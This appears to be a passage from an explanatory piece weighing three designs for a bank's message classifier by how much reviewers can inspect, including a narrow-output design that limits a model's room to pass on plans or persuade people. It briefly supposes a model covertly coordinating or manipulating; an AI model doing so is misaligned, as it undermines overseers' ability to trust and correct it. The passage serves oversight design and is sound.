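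A model can condense many examples into a short guide of written rules that every later step reads. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) takes this approach. A reviewer reads the guide once instead of checking a new set of examples for every answer, and can correct a bad rule directly. The model that writes the guide may need to read the whole archive, so its reasoning is no easier to inspect, but it can influence later steps only through wording that people have approved. The bank can test the guide on labelled messages that this model never read to see how much the guide leaves out.

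The third design lets one step read everything but restricts its output. A full-context reasoner at the bank could return only one of the 77 labels. Each answer would then carry at most log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, and a thousand answers would carry less than 800 bytes. This leaves little room to pass on plans or persuade anyone, and the model keeps the accuracy it gains from the archive.

The reviewer still can't see why the model chose a label and has to rely on testing. If 300 randomly chosen labels are all correct, the error rate is probably below 1%. A fault that affects one message in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in that sample. A single wrong label can also do harm. If the model marks a report of a stolen card as a routine question, the card may stay active. The limit on output is also much weaker when the model has to write a translation or a report.

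| Design | What a reviewer can see | What stays hidden | What the system loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged retrieval | The examples behind each answer | Important examples that the ranker missed | Patterns spread across the archive |
| Written rules | The whole guide, before anyone uses it | Why the writer chose those rules | Whatever the guide leaves out or can't express |
| Full context, narrow output | The archive and the final label | How the archive led to the label | Explanations and free-form answers |

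Logged retrieval is probably the best starting point for the bank, because similar examples work well for sorting messages and reviewers can read them quickly. The choice is harder for a hospital that classifies skin images, because written rules describe a disease's appearance poorly and similar-looking images may show different diseases. A full-context step with a narrow output might be the most accurate option there, but doctors would have to judge it by its track record instead of its reasoning.
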